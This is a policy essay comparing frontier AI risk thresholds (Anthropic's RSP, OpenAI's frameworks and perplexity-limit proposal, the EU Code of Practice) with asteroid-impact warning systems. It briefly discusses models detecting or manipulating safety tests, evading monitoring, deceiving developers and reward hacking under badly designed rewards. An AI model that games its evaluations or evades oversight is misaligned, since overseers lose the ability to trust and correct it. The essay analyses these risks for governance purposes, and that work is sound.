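Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared the two approaches in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold limits the harm directly, for example by requiring that a system not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a few percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They thought regulators had the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

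This seems a sensible compromise. In the example, a company would have to state how many attackers it assumed, and critics could dispute that number separately from the test results.

### Anthropic's policy step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems with the wrong goals, and for automated research. The research threshold matters because AI that speeds up AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

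Anthropic counts the research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research. The second case requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest rate it achieved over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. This progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and automation must plausibly account for much of the increase.

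Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined yearly gain is ninefold. At double the rate, it is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less.

Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold in its policy has been passed. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had become difficult to rule out that a model had passed an earlier version of the research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about research. Part of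 the case rested on a staff survey, which METR thought was little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

Once a system passes the research threshold, Anthropic plans to do the following:

- pursue ambitious security research
- keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems
- test its models for dangerous goals and its safeguards for weaknesses
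- publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed

Anthropic also lists stronger safeguards that it thinks the whole industry needs. For example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if its competitors don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Before 2026, its policy promised adequate safeguards regardless of what its competitors did.

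Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) leaves the final decision to the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals' systems are dangerous too, the board and the trust must approve it. An April amendment gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

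The February text also commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that its models are safe. In the other, all its competitors with comparable models have strong safeguards, and Anthropic has to match them. Neither covers the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He is right about most of the safeguards, but the procedural duties are firmer. For example, Anthropic must get an outside review if a risk report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk.

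The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A High system needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development. OpenAI's leaders decide, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee. One sign of Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that doubled its rate of progress could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

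### The European Union's rule on acceptable risk

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must define measurable tiers of model capability for each major risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The developer may also include risk estimates but does not have to.

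The developer then has to allow a safety margin, explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable by its own criteria. Otherwise, it may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

The EU therefore holds companies to thresholds they choose themselves. Koessler and her colleagues thought regulators should explore setting the acceptable level of risk, but the code leaves that to developers. The code does require developers to defend their choice to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, which is more than either company's framework requires.

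### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

METR examined research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

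METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

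The estimated ratio of 1.9 was close to the policy's threshold of 2. If the interval describes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio was above 2 is about 40%. The baseline also matters, as it does on the Palermo Scale. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period of progress, but METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If progress was 20% faster in an earlier period, the ratio falls to about 1.6. The index could also exaggerate real improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

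Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless read the report and the policy as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy's requirements for Anthropic were the same in either case.

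Acting on an expectation is reasonable in itself. Every asteroid warning concerns an impact that hasn't happened, and waiting for several generations of models to confirm the doubling would have left less time to respond. Anthropic could also expect its rate of progress to rise without contradicting itself, because the rule against expecting a probability to rise on average doesn't apply to a rate of progress.

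But an expectation about future models is even harder for outsiders to check than a claim about existing ones. The filing offers some reassurance, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. It also gave Anthropic a reason to sound confident about future progress, because the share sale it described was to raise up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

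### Comparison with an asteroid warning

The table sets Anthropic's announcement beside the 2025 warning about asteroid 2024 YR4.

| | 2024 YR4 | Anthropic's research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who computes | Three monitoring centers, from shared observations | Anthropic, from its own data |
| Who can check | Anyone with suitable software | Evaluators whom Anthropic admits |
| Who must be told | US agencies, SMPAG and, through the UN, every member state | The board and the trust, then the public through risk reports |
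| What must follow | Further notices, and a decision by SMPAG on whether to plan missions | The company's planned safeguards and, in some cases, an outside review |

The most serious difference is in who can check the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said revealing what drives the acceleration of Anthropic's AI development would be commercially sensitive and could provide "a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

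McCandlish's second reason has no counterpart in astronomy, where publishing an asteroid's position doesn't make an impact more likely. Publishing a faster way to develop AI might bring a catastrophe closer, which justifies some secrecy, but the company that benefits from the secrecy also decides how much is needed.

METR's access still let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which outsiders could not have done. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Adding a second evaluator that works separately from the same data would make the arrangement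 more like that of the three asteroid centers.

Neither version of Anthropic's policy names a government that the company must notify when a model crosses a capability threshold. A California law signed in 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Crossing a capability threshold is not by itself an incident under the law, so officials may first learn of it from a summary or the news.

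Meeting an asteroid threshold does not strictly determine what happens next either. When 2024 YR4 met SMPAG's planning criterion, SMPAG decided to wait, but it set a date for reconsidering. Anthropic's most substantial recent step seems not to have been a response to its threshold. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October about a delay of more than a month, two weeks before it said it had met the threshold.

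Anthropic can also rewrite the threshold. It has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The February version measured acceleration against progress from 2018 to 2024, and the July version uses a different baseline. Some revision is sensible while everyone is still learning, and Anthropic publishes the changes. SMPAG's criteria have stayed the same since 2017, so it is much easier to tell whether a threshold has been passed.

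### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A threshold shared by all developers would avoid some of these problems. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

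Their main yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

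Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that limiting pretraining loss would not contain the risk. Reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and rewards a model for completing tasks, can greatly increase the model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's index of benchmark results.

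| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using perplexity alone. They are weaker evidence against the actual proposal, since Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations and would make the first limit depend on how well developers can monitor their models. But the proposal doesn't say how good that monitoring must be or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

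Kaplan also warned that a company close to the limit could game the measure by stopping pretraining there and putting its effort into reinforcement learning. The model would keep improving, but badly designed rewards could teach it to pursue high rewards instead of the intended goal, in which case the limit would have made the model more dangerous. Comparing companies is also difficult because, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, scores change with the training data and with how a developer divides text into tokens.

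An asteroid's orbit doesn't change in response to a 1% impact-probability threshold. Analysts can shift the calculated probability by giving some observations less weight, but other centers with the same observations would notice. With AI, the system being tested may also affect the result. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. Kaplan reports that larger Claude models score better on automated tests for misaligned behavior, but cautions that they are also better at recognizing tests.

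Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks run after all training is finished, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Developers can influence these too, but keeping several artificially low at once would be harder. He also recommends placing outside auditors inside AI companies, where they could see whether a company had changed its training to stay under a limit.

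Governments face the same problem when they use computing power as a threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. If his figure includes reinforcement learning, which the law counts, those models fall outside the definition even though they are among the most capable in the world.

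### Plans for responding to a warning

The most direct proposal for a joint response predates these limits. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, suggested that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. All of them would resume only after analyzing the danger and taking adequate precautions. A joint pause would remove the main reason Anthropic gives for not promising to stop alone, but Alaga and Schuett recognized that an agreement among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law.

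Existing AI rules with graded deadlines mostly apply after harm has occurred, whereas asteroid thresholds apply before an impact. Under the EU's code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. These deadlines help officials respond to harm. California's definition of an incident is somewhat closer to an early warning, because it includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

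Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, even if no harm has occurred. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, which exempts work on safety and security. The longer wait would often leave Anthropic's researchers working with a model one or two generations old, because the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The techtrenches.dev essay objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and that outsiders can't see whether it keeps to the 14 days. Auditors inside the company could check both how it classifies research and whether it keeps to the wait.

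Anthropic's policy suggests another improvement, which is to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder versions of the same safeguards. Anthropic's estimates show how this might have worked in 2026. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, it put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. A later estimate was 1.7, and METR's was 1.9. A first threshold at 1.5 would have taken effect seven weeks before Anthropic said it had reached the existing one. At the first threshold, the company could have notified the government and brought in a second outside evaluator, both of which cost far less than a pause.
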